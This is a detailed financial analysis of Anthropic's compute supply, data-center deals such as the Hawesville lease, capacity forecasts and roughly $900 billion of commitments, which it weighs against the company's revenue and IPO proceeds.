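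Anthropic is about to sell shares, which gives it a reason to say this, so its actions are better evidence. It limited its customers' usage in the spring, then spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute at perhaps twice the long-term price. It is unlikely to have done that if it had spare capacity.

Outsiders saw signs of a shortage too. A Bloomberg story from April, carried by The Edge Singapore, reported that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online as demand surged. OpenAI told investors in a memo that month that Anthropic was short of compute (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also repeated an analyst's guess that this was why Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners, which is weak evidence, especially coming from a competitor. The market as a whole was tight, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported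 in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent this year.

By the autumn, the shortage may have eased. Anthropic spent far more on compute in the third quarter than in the second, but it added only $5.4 billion of revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a lack of chips had been the only thing holding back sales, growth should have sped up. SpaceX's chips were expensive, so capacity grew more slowly than spending, which partly explains the result. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mostly blames the product, because users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

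### What does Anthropic use its compute for?

Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Less than a third of that, under $3 billion, went to serving customers, and it supported $16.3 billion of revenue. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

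Anthropic's shortage is therefore partly a choice. If research and training take two-thirds of its compute, moving a tenth of that two-thirds to customers would increase the capacity for serving them by about a fifth. Some training clusters would be hard to convert, but many could be used to answer prompts. Anthropic evidently thinks the research is worth more than the sales it gives up.

Anthropic wants more compute to compete over the next models. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An AI agent doing research needs compute both to run and to carry out the experiments it designs. A human researcher can supervise only so many experiments, but a company can keep adding agents as long as it has chips, so this demand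 has no obvious limit.

Serving customers is the part of its compute demand that Anthropic controls least. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue converted to a yearly rate, was $9 billion at the end of 2025. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that this figure had passed $47 billion. It reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, as Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

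Neither Anthropic nor TeraWulf has announced how Anthropic will use Hawesville. The campus will be large enough for serious training work, but its halls will open in stages over about half a year. A staged opening is better suited to answering customers' prompts and running smaller experiments, because each hall can be used for that work as soon as it opens. Anthropic can also change how it uses the site later, so the first use may not be the main one over 20 years.

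### How much compute does Anthropic have now?

Anthropic does not publish its total capacity in gigawatts. The usual figure for the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, comes from the memo OpenAI wrote to persuade investors that it was ahead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) still uses this figure, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Epoch AI has some evidence of its own that the 1.4 GW figure is about right. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, had over 600 MW of critical IT load in late 2025, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, while 1.4 GW would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. This gap could be because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and because Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's.

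Anthropic's spending gives a rough estimate of its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Apart from the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, it spent about $4.9 billion, an annual rate of $19.5 billion. A gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year under Epoch AI's cost model and $9.8 billion at the cloud price estimated for River Bend, so that money would pay for 2.0 to 2.3 GW. At the price SpaceX charged in June, the short-term compute adds about 0.6 GW.

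The same method gives 1.35 to 1.55 GW for the first quarter, which fits well with 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. The estimate could still be off by several hundred megawatts because Anthropic's discounts are unknown.

By the end of December, Anthropic will probably have between 3.5 and 5 GW of compute capacity. SpaceX's full service should provide about 1.1 GW, if its price per GPU has not changed since June, and Amazon aimed to switch on about 1 GW of new capacity during 2026. OpenAI's forecast of 3 to 4 GW for Anthropic now looks a little low, but OpenAI made it before Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

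### How much will it have in 2027 and 2028?

The forecasts differ more for later years. OpenAI's forecasts come from Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, and the forecasts by Measured AI, a newsletter about data center construction, come from Parekh.

| End of year | OpenAI's memo, April 2026 | Measured AI, October 2026 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
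| 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.0–1.9 GW |
| 2026 | 3–4 GW | 5 GW | 3.5–5 GW |
| 2027 | 7–8 GW | 9.5 GW | 7–9.5 GW |
| 2028 | No forecast | Over 15 GW | 10–15 GW |

Anthropic's contracts support an estimate of about 8 GW of compute at the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's firm longer-term commitments will cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. At the same prices per gigawatt, that would pay for an average of 4.7 to 5.4 GW over the year. If capacity kept growing at the pace this implies, Anthropic would have about 8 to 9 GW by December 2027, even without SpaceX. The total would be lower if some of the money is for buildings that do not have chips yet.

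The sites identified so far also make Measured AI's 9.5 GW look optimistic. The Better Data Center Project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of Anthropic's capacity to particular sites, which it expects to be running in 2028. For Anthropic to reach 9.5 GW a year earlier, nearly all of these sites would have to open ahead of schedule, or the cloud providers would have to supply a lot of capacity at unannounced sites.

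The forecast for 2028 depends even more on unidentified sites. Anthropic has contracted for about 15 GW, and between 5.4 and 9.1 GW of that has no known location. A new campus usually takes at least 16 months from lease to first hall, so builders would need to start on most of these sites by about the middle of 2027. Amazon and Google have probably started on some already.

The 15 GW may also be less than it sounds. If it is gross power, it would support only about 11 to 12.5 GW of computers. It probably also includes the most that suppliers have offered. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would cover only about 4 GW on average.

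| Stage | Capacity | Hawesville's 401 MW in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Running in the third quarter of 2026 | 2.6–2.9 GW | Equal to 14–15% |
| Five Fluidstack campuses and Hawesville, under construction or partly open | 1.8 GW | 22% |
| All identified sites, including those already running | 5.9–9.6 GW | 4–7% |
| Everything contracted by October 2026 | About 15 GW | Just under 3% |
| Possible by 2030, from announced deals | Over 30 GW | About 1% |

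The last row comes from 22V Research, which added up Anthropic's announcements and warns that its timing could be imprecise. It also reports that Broadcom expects Anthropic to need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. If each figure counts only that year's new chips, Broadcom alone would supply 15 GW, as much as Anthropic has contracted from all its suppliers. In that case, Broadcom must be counting on orders that Anthropic has not signed yet.

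Hawesville is a small part of Anthropic's projected compute. If Anthropic grows from 9.5 to 15 GW during 2028, as Measured AI projects, it will add as much capacity as Hawesville every 27 days on average.

Megawatts understate the campus's computing capacity, however, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, which were already on sale then, 401 MW would support the equivalent of about 485,000 H100s. That is 41 percent of Anthropic's computing power at the time, from a site with only 29 percent as much power capacity. The chips that Anthropic installs in late 2027 should do even more computation per megawatt.

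### Which deals help now, and which prepare for later?

Of the deals Anthropic made in 2026, SpaceX's and the first part of Amazon's have helped most this year.

| Delivery | Deal and month signed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a month | SpaceX's Colossus 1, May | 300 MW |
| June to December 2026 | Additional SpaceX capacity, June to October | About 0.8 GW, at June's price per GPU |
| By the end of 2026 | First part of Amazon's expansion, April | About 1 GW |
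| 2027 to 2031 | Google and Broadcom's TPUs, April | 3.5–5 GW |
| Late 2027 to mid-2028 | Hawesville, July | 401 MW |
| Late 2027 to mid-2028 | Riot's two Texas sites, August and November, if Anthropic is the tenant | 1,101 MW |
| 2028 to 2031 | Extra TPU capacity from Google and others | Depends on deployment |

Some of these rows overlap, since buildings like Hawesville may house the TPUs. The table also leaves out older deals, such as River Bend, and deals without a clear date. One undated deal is with AMD, which could supply up to 2 GW of GPUs, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

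The deals that deliver in 2026 add up to about 2 GW, and more than half of that is from SpaceX, whose contracts either side can end in the spring. Anthropic therefore has to replace about 1.1 GW of expensive capacity as well as grow. Hawesville could replace a little over a third of it, but only by mid-2028. Before then, most of the new capacity will have to come from River Bend and the new TPUs. Because lead times are so long, Anthropic had to sign the Kentucky lease while it was still short of chips.

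### How does Anthropic compare with OpenAI?

OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, with 1.9 GW against about 1.4 GW. Its lead was a little larger in H100-equivalents, because the Amazon Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses do less work per watt than Nvidia's newer GPUs.

In its April memo, OpenAI said it had identified over 8 GW of capacity and planned to have 30 GW by 2030. Key Context's source added that it could see where another 14 GW might come from. Comparing the 8 GW with Anthropic's 15 GW is unfair to OpenAI because Anthropic's number is six months newer and includes capacity without a known site. OpenAI's compute deals were still worth more in September, at about $750 billion to Anthropic's $517 billion, according to Parekh.

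OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of compute in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. Anthropic would then have about two-thirds as much as OpenAI at the end of that year, a slightly lower ratio than in 2025. This assumes OpenAI meets its forecast, which is hardly certain because many builders are competing for the same equipment.

Anthropic's compute spending suggests a closer race with OpenAI. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and will probably pass $30 billion for the year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion. But Anthropic pays a premium for much of its newest capacity, so its spending has grown faster than its computing power.

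### Could demand fall short?

If Anthropic grows from about 4 GW at the end of 2026 to 15 GW two years later, and chips improve as they have recently, its computing power will rise almost sevenfold. Its run-rate revenue grew by about that much in the first seven months of 2026, but from a very low base, so repeating that growth over those two years may be harder than it seems. Kahn also points out that customers can leave while Anthropic still has to pay for the compute.

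Rivals are the most immediate danger. The third quarter showed how quickly growth can slow when users prefer another company's models. Epoch AI also thinks demand may be surging for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are not far behind in quality, and for routine work many customers might accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price.

Some of Anthropic's current demand may also disappear. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

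More efficient chips and software would let Anthropic serve the same customers with fewer megawatts. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If demand grew more slowly than that for a year or two, compute would become cheap, and Anthropic would still be bound by contracts it signed during a shortage.

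The usual reply is that cheaper compute creates more demand. When the cost of an answer falls, it makes sense to let an agent work on a problem for hours or check its own work several times. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each one. Mowshowitz likewise expects Anthropic to need more than the roughly $800 billion of compute it had committed to by October.

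Anthropic could also give spare chips to its researchers. That would keep the chips from sitting idle, but it would help less with paying for them. Research makes money only if it leads to models that customers buy, and the bills are due long before that.

The better argument for ordering a lot of buildings is that empty space is cheap compared with a shortage. An unused megawatt at Hawesville would cost Anthropic an average of $2.4 million a year in rent. SpaceX's June price was roughly $18 million a year per megawatt above recent rentals of Nvidia's newest chips, so the extra cost of buying a megawatt in an emergency for one year would cover the rent on an empty one for more than seven. Unused cloud capacity is much more expensive, at around $10 million a year per megawatt, so if demand disappoints, Anthropic will lose more per unused megawatt on its cloud minimums than on the Kentucky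 lease.

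## How much has Anthropic promised to pay, and can it?

Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and the buildings and power it requires. Half is due by the end of 2030. After raising almost $118 billion by selling new shares in November 2026, Anthropic could probably make the payments due by the end of 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing, but it would have almost no money left.

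### Why do the published totals differ?

Anthropic left the grand total blank in the first public version of its S-1, from 26 October, so journalists added up the parts they could find. Global Data Center Hub lists the main ones. At 30 June 2026, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, which are fixed or minimum payments for things like cloud computing. It also had about $321.4 billion of leases due to start between 2026 and 2028. Agreements it signed or amended after June added about $245 billion.

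Those three figures add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so the sum is not a reliable total. For example, a contract for dedicated servers can be part lease and part service purchase, and an amended agreement might appear in both the June figures and the later additions.

The sum also omits leases that had already started by June, which neither June figure includes, and deals Anthropic signed after it filed. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, so the sum evidently omits more than it double-counts.

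| Published total | What it covers | Includes Hawesville? |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Purchase commitments at 30 June | No |
| $321.4 billion | Leases not yet commenced at 30 June | No |
| About $245 billion | Minimum payments under agreements signed or amended after 30 June | Very likely |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn's total for cloud contracts | No |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn's total with chip leases added | Probably not |
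| $542–567 billion | Forlini's total, including an estimate for extra TPUs | Unclear |
| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases in the 10 November amendment | Very likely |

Forlini added $417 billion of signed deals to the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for extra TPU capacity. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That cannot be right, because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. The date probably comes from a balance sheet rather than a contract.

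Kahn's $475 billion total includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. That exactly equals the minimum payments to the first three companies in the October filing plus the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might pay SpaceX. The total therefore includes both payments Anthropic cannot avoid and SpaceX payments it can stop next spring.

The November figures are much more complete. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the $895.4 billion total covers purchases and leases, including leases that have not started and agreements Anthropic signed after 30 September. It still excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for compute without a fixed price, such as the extra TPUs. If Anthropic takes all of that capacity, it will pay up to about $1.08 trillion in total.

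### How much of the total is firm?

Anthropic may never have to pay about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), the agreements behind that amount either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions, such as a supplier borrowing money, finding a site or getting a regulator's approval. Only about $4.3 billion of this amount is due in the first 12 months, so cancelling these agreements would hardly reduce Anthropic's bills in the near term.

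Two smaller cloud providers, Lambda and Nscale, account for a good part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. In November, the analyst Nick Patience reported that Anthropic may now terminate its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for its data center lease. Up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. Nscale's chances of finding it have probably got worse. Patience also reports that Nvidia plans to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting such companies, and that its commitments will apply only once they have their own financing and working capacity.

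If both contracts ended, the total Anthropic has promised to pay would fall by almost $80 billion. That would help its finances but leave it short of computing capacity it had planned to use.

It is unclear how Anthropic counts the SpaceX contracts. If it left them at the earliest possible dates next spring, it would avoid $12 billion to $18 billion of fees before the end of September 2027. Conditional payments in the same period total only $4.3 billion, so Anthropic must either treat most of those fees as firm or leave them out of the total.

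If the total includes all $120.5 billion for SpaceX, Anthropic could avoid more than $100 billion of it by giving notice. The amount it must pay would then be closer to $575 billion than $900 billion. Even $575 billion is about eight and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Where does Hawesville fit?

Anthropic signed the Kentucky lease on 6 July, so the June figures don't include it. The expected rent of $19 billion is about 8 percent of the commitments Anthropic added after June and 2 percent of the $900.9 billion.

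Anthropic should owe none of that rent in the 12 months to September 2027, because TeraWulf plans to deliver the first hall in late 2027. With the starting rent and yearly increases estimated earlier, Anthropic would pay about $2.1 billion by the end of 2030, less than half a percent of everything it owes by then. It would pay about $14 billion more from 2031 to 2045, when Hawesville's share of the payments rises to about 3 percent.

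A 20-year lease that starts in early 2028 ends in 2048, so about two years of it fall after 2045. The rent for those years would be about $2.6 billion. This is consistent with Anthropic's timetable, because the company expects only "substantially all" of its later payments to fall by 2045.

Hawesville may also be part of the conditional $213.8 billion. When Anthropic calculated that figure, TeraWulf had not raised the main construction loan, and its electricity agreement was still subject to conditions. But neither company has said publicly whether Anthropic can end the lease if TeraWulf fails to raise the loan.

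### When do the bills arrive?

The timetable comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which reports on the 10 November amendment. The yearly averages are calculated from the article's figures.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
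| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's commitments are hardest to meet from late 2027 to 2030, when payments for chip leases, cloud minimums and new buildings all overlap. In those years it owes an average of about three times its annualized third-quarter compute spending each year. Payments probably rise as more sites open, so the 2030 total could be well above that average.

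After 2030, Anthropic's bills fall because the chip leases, and then the cloud contracts, start to expire. If Anthropic pays the minimums on its three big cloud contracts evenly over time, they account for about $118 billion of the payments after 2030. Most of the other $330 billion is probably for buildings and power.

### How much money does Anthropic have?

Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion, or 55 percent of it, on compute and infrastructure, down from 160 percent of revenue in 2025. Third-quarter revenue was almost $17.0 billion, which brought the nine-month total to $33.24 billion.

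Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the following 12 months. Anthropic also has to pay staff and cover other costs, so it needs either more revenue or savings to make these payments.

Anthropic has plenty of savings. Sean puts its cash at $95.6 billion at the end of September, with another $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. PitchBook (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital and had not yet generated any free cash flow overall. "Raised" would have been more accurate than "deployed", since Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

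Anthropic's reported third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of its ability to pay. About $21.9 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge, mostly because notes that convert into shares became more valuable as the company did.

The share offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from new shares at $83 each, before the banks' fees. Existing shareholders also sold almost $2 billion worth of shares and kept that money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a lower figure because the banks had not yet used their option to buy extra shares, but even that amount, $81.3 billion, was a record.

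AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, also bought $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares at the same price. All seven sell chips, memory or cloud computing, or make chips for companies that do. Their investment would cover 37 percent of what Anthropic owes in the first 12 months, and much of that spending will go back to them. Google and AMD had already promised to invest more in Anthropic, so some of this money may count toward those promises.

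Anthropic's savings and the proceeds from both sales total about $249.5 billion, three and a half times the first year's bill. If all its revenue went to other costs, the money would last until about the spring of 2029.

### What happens if growth slows?

A simple test is how long the money lasts at different rates of growth, assuming that 70 percent of revenue is available for the commitments and 30 percent goes to costs other than compute. Anthropic's compute spending and adjusted operating income of $2.46 billion in the third quarter imply that those other costs took about 27 percent of revenue. The adjusted income excludes some costs, such as non-cash donation charges.

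The calculation starts from annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion and savings of $249.5 billion, and spreads the payments evenly from October 2027 to December 2030.

| Revenue | In the year to September 2030 | Savings left at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third and stays there | $45 billion | None; they run out around March 2030, and Anthropic ends the year $68 billion short |
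| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $68 billion | Almost exactly zero |
| Grows 25 percent a year | $166 billion | $176 billion |

With no revenue growth, Anthropic could therefore just about pay everything it owes through 2030. With growth of 25 percent a year, it would draw on its savings until 2030 but never run low. With growth of 50 percent a year, revenue would cover the first year's payments and nearly all of the second's, then exceed later payments by a wide margin.

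Growth of 50 percent a year is slow for Anthropic, whose revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter alone. To cover the $70.7 billion out of revenue in the first year, it needs to grow about 17 percent a quarter. Customers also seem to want more than Anthropic can deliver. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini.

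The extra TPUs make the no-growth case tighter. If Anthropic took all of them and paid evenly from 2028 to 2031, it would owe another $94 billion to $113 billion by the end of 2030. It would then be about $100 billion short if revenue stayed flat, and have around $75 billion left if it grew 25 percent. Anthropic presumably would not want all of the TPUs if demand were flat, but it is unclear how many it could refuse.

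The test leaves out other factors, some that help Anthropic and some that hurt it. Anthropic will earn interest on its savings, perhaps $10 billion in the first year at 4 percent. It also has the unused credit and can delay some payments to Broadcom by issuing notes. But the commitments do not cover all of its future compute. Anthropic will need to buy electricity for some sites, and if the total includes only the part of the SpaceX contracts that it cannot cancel, keeping those chips past the spring will cost more. Price cuts could also reduce revenue. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth in the third quarter.

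Anthropic's obvious way to cover a shortfall is to sell more shares. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, even as the main US stock indexes reached seven-month lows. Patience values the company at nearly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it might have to issue. Raising another $100 billion at that value would give new investors only about 6 percent of the company.

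But Anthropic would most need the money after its revenue had disappointed investors. If the company were worth $300 billion by then, selling enough new shares to cover the worst-case shortfall of $68 billion would give the buyers about 18 percent of it. Existing shareholders would hate that, but the company would be far from bankrupt. The greater danger is that investors lose all confidence, because Anthropic might then be unable to sell shares at any reasonable price.

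### Customers can leave, but the payments are fixed

Kahn reports that Anthropic tells investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Anthropic wrote this before it had the money from the share offering, and the no-growth case suggests the statement is now slightly too strong for the years to 2030. It is still a fair description of the business, because Anthropic cannot rely on its cash reserves indefinitely.

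Most of Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of its revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. That would cover about 15 percent of the payments due in the year to September 2027, or roughly 1 percent of the $900.9 billion total.

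Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. These contracts pass some of the risk on to customers, but the lower prices reduce Anthropic's revenue per unit of compute. Customers have little reason to commit for as long as Anthropic has, since they expect prices to fall and may prefer another company's model next year.

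Usage-based revenue can rise or fall quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, which means its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Many of them have probably not settled on how much AI they need. If they found a way to do the same work with a third less usage, Anthropic would be in the worst case in the table without losing any customers.

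More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic $100,000 or more over the previous year, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each, so losing one or two would not matter much. The bigger danger is that they all cut back at once, because of a recession or a much better model from a competitor.

### A 20-year building outlasts its chips

Anthropic's commitments also vary in length. Its chip leases from Broadcom run five years, the big cloud contracts about six and a half to ten years, and some of the building and power contracts 20 years. By the mid-2030s it will mostly owe money for buildings and electricity, and it will have to buy or lease new chips to use them.

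The $900.9 billion does not include those future chips. Replacing the first set of chips at Hawesville every five years would cost about $30 billion at TeraWulf's estimate, more than the entire rent.

The same is true of the company as a whole. If about $300 billion of the payments after 2030 are for buildings and power, and chips cost about 1.7 times as much as rent and electricity, as in the Hawesville estimate, Anthropic would spend roughly $500 billion on chips to keep those sites full. It has not promised to buy those chips, but if it doesn't, it will be paying for empty data halls.

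A long lease can also work in the tenant's favor. If the Kentucky rent rises about 2.7 percent a year, as TeraWulf's figures imply, and construction costs rise faster, Anthropic will have cheaper space in the 2030s than competitors who sign later. New chips should also do more computing with the same 401 MW, so the rent would buy more useful work each year.

That depends on whether the building can hold the new chips. Racks that need much more power or different cooling could force expensive changes halfway through the lease. On-site gas plants are a larger problem, because few could easily serve another customer if Anthropic stopped paying. Hawesville is safer in that respect, because almost any large electricity user would value its grid connection.

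### Is Anthropic planning for a bad outcome?

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

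Even if Anthropic's forecasts are good, there is about a one in ten chance that revenue will fall below the 10th percentile it planned for. Anthropic would not necessarily fail in that case, because it could raise money or cut other spending.

Anthropic's commitments have grown greatly since that speech. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that had not yet begun, if they did not overlap, totaled about $105 billion, which was about 12 times its run-rate revenue of $9 billion. The $900.9 billion is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The two totals cover slightly different things, but Anthropic seems to have let its commitments grow roughly in line with its sales, which is at least consistent with having a rule.

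The rule works only if the forecast is accurate, and Anthropic hasn't published the forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in seven months, so it has very little data on what a bad year looks like. Its low-case forecast may well rise with every good quarter, which would lead it to order the most compute just before growth slows. Anthropic also admits it has underestimated its needs before, which would incline any company to raise its forecasts.

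Under the payment schedule, Anthropic would have run out of money around April 2029 if it had not sold shares in November and its revenue had stayed flat at the third-quarter rate. So even its cautious forecast when it signed these contracts must have assumed either some growth or a large share sale. Neither was unreasonable to expect in the summer of 2026, but a share sale depended on stock market conditions.

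Matt Scherer, a critic of the AI industry's finances, thinks the risk has moved to the public. Scherer (2026) argues in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* that workers, small investors and retirees will be "left holding the bag" when the bills come due. Scherer also objects that no one has audited the 2026 results and that the industry's circular deals make its finances hard to judge.

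Scherer is right that public shareholders now carry much of the risk. They paid $93.5 billion for their shares and would lose money long before a landlord or lender did. Pension funds and index funds may buy the shares without anyone having read the commitments. The complaint about audits is weaker, because companies commonly go public with unaudited figures for the latest quarters, and auditors checked Anthropic's accounts for 2023 to 2025.

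Anthropic's payments are also unlikely to come due as suddenly as Scherer implies. It owes less than a tenth of the total in the first year and has more than enough cash to cover that. Shareholders should see signs of trouble in the quarterly results, probably years before a missed payment. That may not help them much, since the share price would fall as soon as other investors saw the same signs.

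Mowshowitz takes almost the opposite view from Scherer, arguing that Anthropic has spent very little of the money it raised and will need even more compute. His view seems more accurate for the next two or three years. Hardly anyone, including Anthropic, can say how much compute an AI company will need in the 2030s.

### What could Anthropic do with space it does not need?

If demand fell short, Anthropic would probably give notice to SpaceX first. It could do so within months, and would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate. It could also drop contracts whose suppliers had missed a deadline, as Lambda has. Most of the remaining contracts are ones it cannot cancel.

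Anthropic could then try to sublet, renting the space or the computers to someone else while remaining responsible for the original lease. SpaceX did something similar when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and made a lot of money because chips were scarce. Anthropic would probably be subletting in a much worse market, because whatever had reduced demand for Claude might have hurt other AI companies too.

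Anthropic could bear the loss on buildings alone. If it sublet all of Hawesville for half the average rent, it would lose about $475 million a year. It would lose about $6 billion a year if it did the same with 5 GW of similar space. Finding takers for unused chips would be harder, because chips lose value quickly and Anthropic has to pay for them within about five years.

Anthropic could also assign the lease to a new tenant and owe nothing more. Landlords and their lenders usually have to agree, and they would want a tenant at least as reliable as Anthropic. At Hawesville, Google would also have to decide whether to guarantee the new tenant's rent. A large cloud company would be the easiest replacement, and Google might want the campus.

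TeraWulf has not disclosed whether Anthropic may sublet or assign the Kentucky lease. Anthropic could also offer TeraWulf a payment to end the lease early. A tenant close to bankruptcy can sometimes negotiate a smaller payment, because the law limits what a landlord can claim for future rent. But TeraWulf would have little reason to accept a low offer, since Google would have to pay the rent or a termination fee if Anthropic stopped paying.
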